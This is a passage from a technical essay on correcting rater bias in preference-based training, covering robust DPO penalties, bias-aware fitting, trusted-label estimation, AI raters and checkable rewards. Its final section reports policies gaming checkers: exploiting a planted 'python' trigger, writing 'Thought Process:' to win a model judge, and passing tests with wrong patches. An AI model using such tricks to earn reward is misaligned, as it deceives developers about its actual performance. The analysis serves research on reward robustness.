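Let g be the reward gap that the model gives a pair. The loss is −log σ(g) if the label favours the first response and −log σ(−g) if it favours the second. The expected loss weights these by the probability of each label, so its graph against that probability is a straight line. Over an interval that extends ρ to either side, its highest value must be at one end. That value exceeds the one in the middle by ρ times the difference between the two losses, and the difference is exactly |g|. So

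worst-case loss = ordinary loss + ρ·|g|

In DPO, g is β times the change in the policy's log-odds, so the penalty is ρβ times the average absolute value of that change. Li and colleagues centre the interval on the target probability, which developers don't know, but centring it on the raters' probability q gives the same penalty.

For a fixed pair, the penalty moves the predicted probability towards 0.5 by ρ. If q is already within ρ of 0.5, the fitted gap is zero. With ρ = 0.05, the results are:

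| Target p | Skew | Raters' q | Target gap | Ordinary fit | Robust fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The robust fit is exactly right when the skew has exaggerated a preference, but when the skew has understated one, the fit understates it further. The labels are the same in the last two rows, so the penalty can't adapt to the direction of the skew. It only makes the model less confident, which shrinks the gaps the policy is trained on and keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

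Choosing ρ is difficult too. In the bakery example, the skew relative to the raters' considered view was 0.25. A bound of 0.05 would leave the model predicting a 65% preference for praise. A bound of 0.25 would cover the skew, but the model would learn nothing from any pair on which fewer than 75% of raters agreed.

In Li and colleagues' setting, the policy being trained generates both responses in each comparison. A policy that nearly always gives the same response therefore incurs little penalty, because it rarely produces two different responses to compare. In their example with two possible responses that start out equally likely, the penalty rises until the policy gives one of them about 82% of the time, and then falls.

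Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, guard against a change in the mix of data instead. They train a reward model on

the lowest, over reward models, of the highest loss over datasets within ρ of the original

In practice, their algorithm gives extra weight to the examples in each batch that the model predicts worst. This helped on average when they tested the models on new kinds of task. With many labels on a single pair, reweighting can move the recorded share by up to ρ, which has the same effect as Li and colleagues' penalty. But reweighting can't reverse a label when each pair has only one. Changing the mix of prompts also won't remove a skew towards length if raters favour length on every kind of prompt.

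### A known suspect feature

Knowing the direction of a skew allows a more targeted correction. The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived and the rewritten training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used both rely on a designer naming the feature that deserves less credit. *BA-DPO* instead gives each rater k a number t(k) for how much they favour the feature:

log-odds of preferring the first response = reward gap + t(k)·D

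where D is 1 if only the first response has the feature, −1 if only the second has it, and 0 otherwise. Training fits these numbers together with the policy.

The researchers tested this with simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of name. Ordinary DPO raised the share of those names from about half to 96–99%, and the new method removed 81–95% of the increase. In a test with real raters, where length was the suspect feature, the new method removed about half of the lengthening DPO had caused.

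The identification argument still applies despite this success, because the labels can't show how much of the preference for length is a lean. In these runs, the shared preference mostly went into t(k), which leaves the feature about as common as it was in the starting policy. A designer can choose another rate, and the paper describes that choice as normative. If longer answers are better, the method can take away credit they deserve.

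A designer can also correct too much. R-DPO, which penalises length directly, removed 77–89% of the lengthening, but its rewards predicted raters' choices less well on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the shorter answer. When they declared only one of the two planted features to their own method, the policy kept the other feature and part of the declared one.

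Removing one feature can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The penalty may have encouraged the model to drop its hedges, because hedging takes words.

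Removing a reward's preference for longer answers can make a policy's answers more confident. Suppose length and expressed confidence follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, so confident answers tend to be shorter. The reward gives length a weight of 0.4 and confidence a weight of 0.3. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy raises average confidence by (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. Setting the weight on length to zero removes the −0.5 × 0.4 term, so the increase becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

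Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere or goes too far. This holds even if the test uses the true reward, because the harm appears only in the newly optimised policy's responses. They recommend optimising policies against the corrected reward and tracking several features as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show it had worked.

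Sometimes a designer knows whether a feature should raise or lower the reward, but not by how much. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits rewards to a rubric, a list of named behaviours, and restricts the weights of undesirable behaviours to zero or less. The reward model therefore can't reward sycophancy directly. But if the labels favour sycophancy, the best permitted weight will usually be zero rather than the negative weight the designer wants, and other rubric behaviours that tend to accompany sycophancy can still receive more weight.

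### A small set of trusted labels

The most direct remedy is to measure p. A developer could take a random sample of pairs and have them labelled by people whose judgement defines the target, such as doctors with time to check their sources. Comparing their choices with the ordinary labels gives an estimate of δ. This method needs trusted judgements on only a sample, whereas the exact version of foresighted policy optimisation needs the true utility of every response.

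On an evenly split question, the average of n independent labels has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Reducing this to 0.01 takes 2,500 trusted labels, and being about 95% confident that the average is within 0.01 of the true value takes about 10,000. These figures assume we already know the raters' q precisely.

The 2,500 trusted labels can come from many different pairs, but they then measure an average skew, which can hide skews in opposite directions on casual and technical questions. Measuring the skew separately for ten kinds of prompt, to the same precision, would take 25,000 trusted labels. Labels on pairs that differ in both length and formatting can help measure the length and formatting skews at once.

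Cheap labels from a language model can reduce the number somewhat. Frankel and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which has the model label both the small trusted set and a much larger set. For an average preference, the estimate is

trusted average + λ·(model's average on the large set − model's average on the trusted set)

The two model averages have the same expected value if both sets are random samples from the same source. Their difference then has an average of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ, even if the model's labels are badly skewed. If the model tends to agree with the trusted raters, the added term cancels some of the chance error in the small sample. For evenly split labels and an unlimited supply of model labels, the best λ gives:

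| Agreement between model and trusted raters | Trusted labels for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 2,500 |
| 80% | about 1,600 |
| 95% | about 475 |

Adding model labels can't lower these numbers. In training, the variance of each gradient estimate has a similar lower limit, proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of trusted labels.

The method fails if the two sets come from different sources. Suppose a model favours longer answers by 2 percentage points on simple questions and 12 on technical ones. If all the trusted labels are on simple questions, the correction removes only 2 points, leaving a 10-point skew on technical questions.

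Frankel and colleagues use a weighting that trades bias against variance. It leaves a bias of (1 − a)·B, where a is the weight on the trusted correction and B is the model's gradient bias. With B = 0.05 and a = 0.5, the remaining bias is 0.025. The weighting may minimise the error of a single step, but the remaining bias still shifts the equilibrium. The paper also describes a version that drives this bias to zero over time.

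Even with the unbiased version, reusing the same 2,500 trusted labels turns their chance error of about 0.01 into a fixed bias. Any skew in the trusted raters' judgement also enters the result uncorrected.

### Language models as raters

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human raters with a language model. This changes the probability q, which may move closer to the target or farther from it. Labels also become so cheap that developers can collect many more of them, which reduces sampling noise until the skew is the larger source of error.

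Written instructions don't necessarily remove a skew. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted its rewards to preferences from Google's Gemma model, whose instructions came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. That document explicitly discourages sycophancy, which would suggest a negative weight on it, but the fitted weight was positive.

Model preferences may also differ from those of the people who use the answers. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared AI preferences with real engagement on online platforms. The AI preferences were consistent with one another but didn't reliably match what users engaged with, and they may have given too much weight to explicit logical presentation. The mismatch doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since engagement is a poor target for many purposes, but it does show that agreement between models can't replace a check against the chosen target.

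Using several models as judges helps less than one might expect. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, that result would imply a correlation of about 0.44, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above about 2.3 independent votes.

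A developer can combine human and AI labels effectively by treating them as separate measurements. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives each source its own preference probability and uses the human labels to correct the AI ones. This worked better than simply mixing the two.

### Checkable rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers can avoid preference labels altogether by checking an answer against a reference or running a program's tests. This removes raters' liking for length or flattery from the reward, but checkers make mistakes of their own. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of correct ones, at random. Then

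average reward = f + (1 − f − m)·(1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not)

The constant f cancels when training compares answers. The factor 1 − f − m shrinks the reward gap, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as a larger KL coefficient β. If 10% of wrong answers pass and 40% of correct ones fail, the factor is 0.5, which is equivalent to doubling β.

Random errors can therefore do little harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though training reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But tolerance varies, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

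Real checkers make systematic errors. Simple rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 7–14% of correct ones, often because of notation. The policy may then learn to write answers in the format the checker expects, which is usually a minor problem. Program tests more often err by accepting incorrect code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one software benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

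Mistaken acceptances are dangerous when the policy can learn to cause them. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers made a checker wrongly accept answers containing the trigger "python", and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Model-based judges can have such triggers without anyone planting them. For example, one policy trained against a model judge learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

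The exponential formula for the ideal policy helps explain why hard questions are especially vulnerable to tricks that fool the checker. Suppose the starting policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time and uses such a trick 10% of the time. The correct answer and the trick earn the same reward, so optimisation multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. With a small enough β, the policy uses the trick about 91% of the time.

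Developers can measure a checker's errors with trusted labels, but the result may not hold for long. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A developer who measured the checker's errors only at the start of training would have greatly underestimated how many wrong answers it later rewarded.
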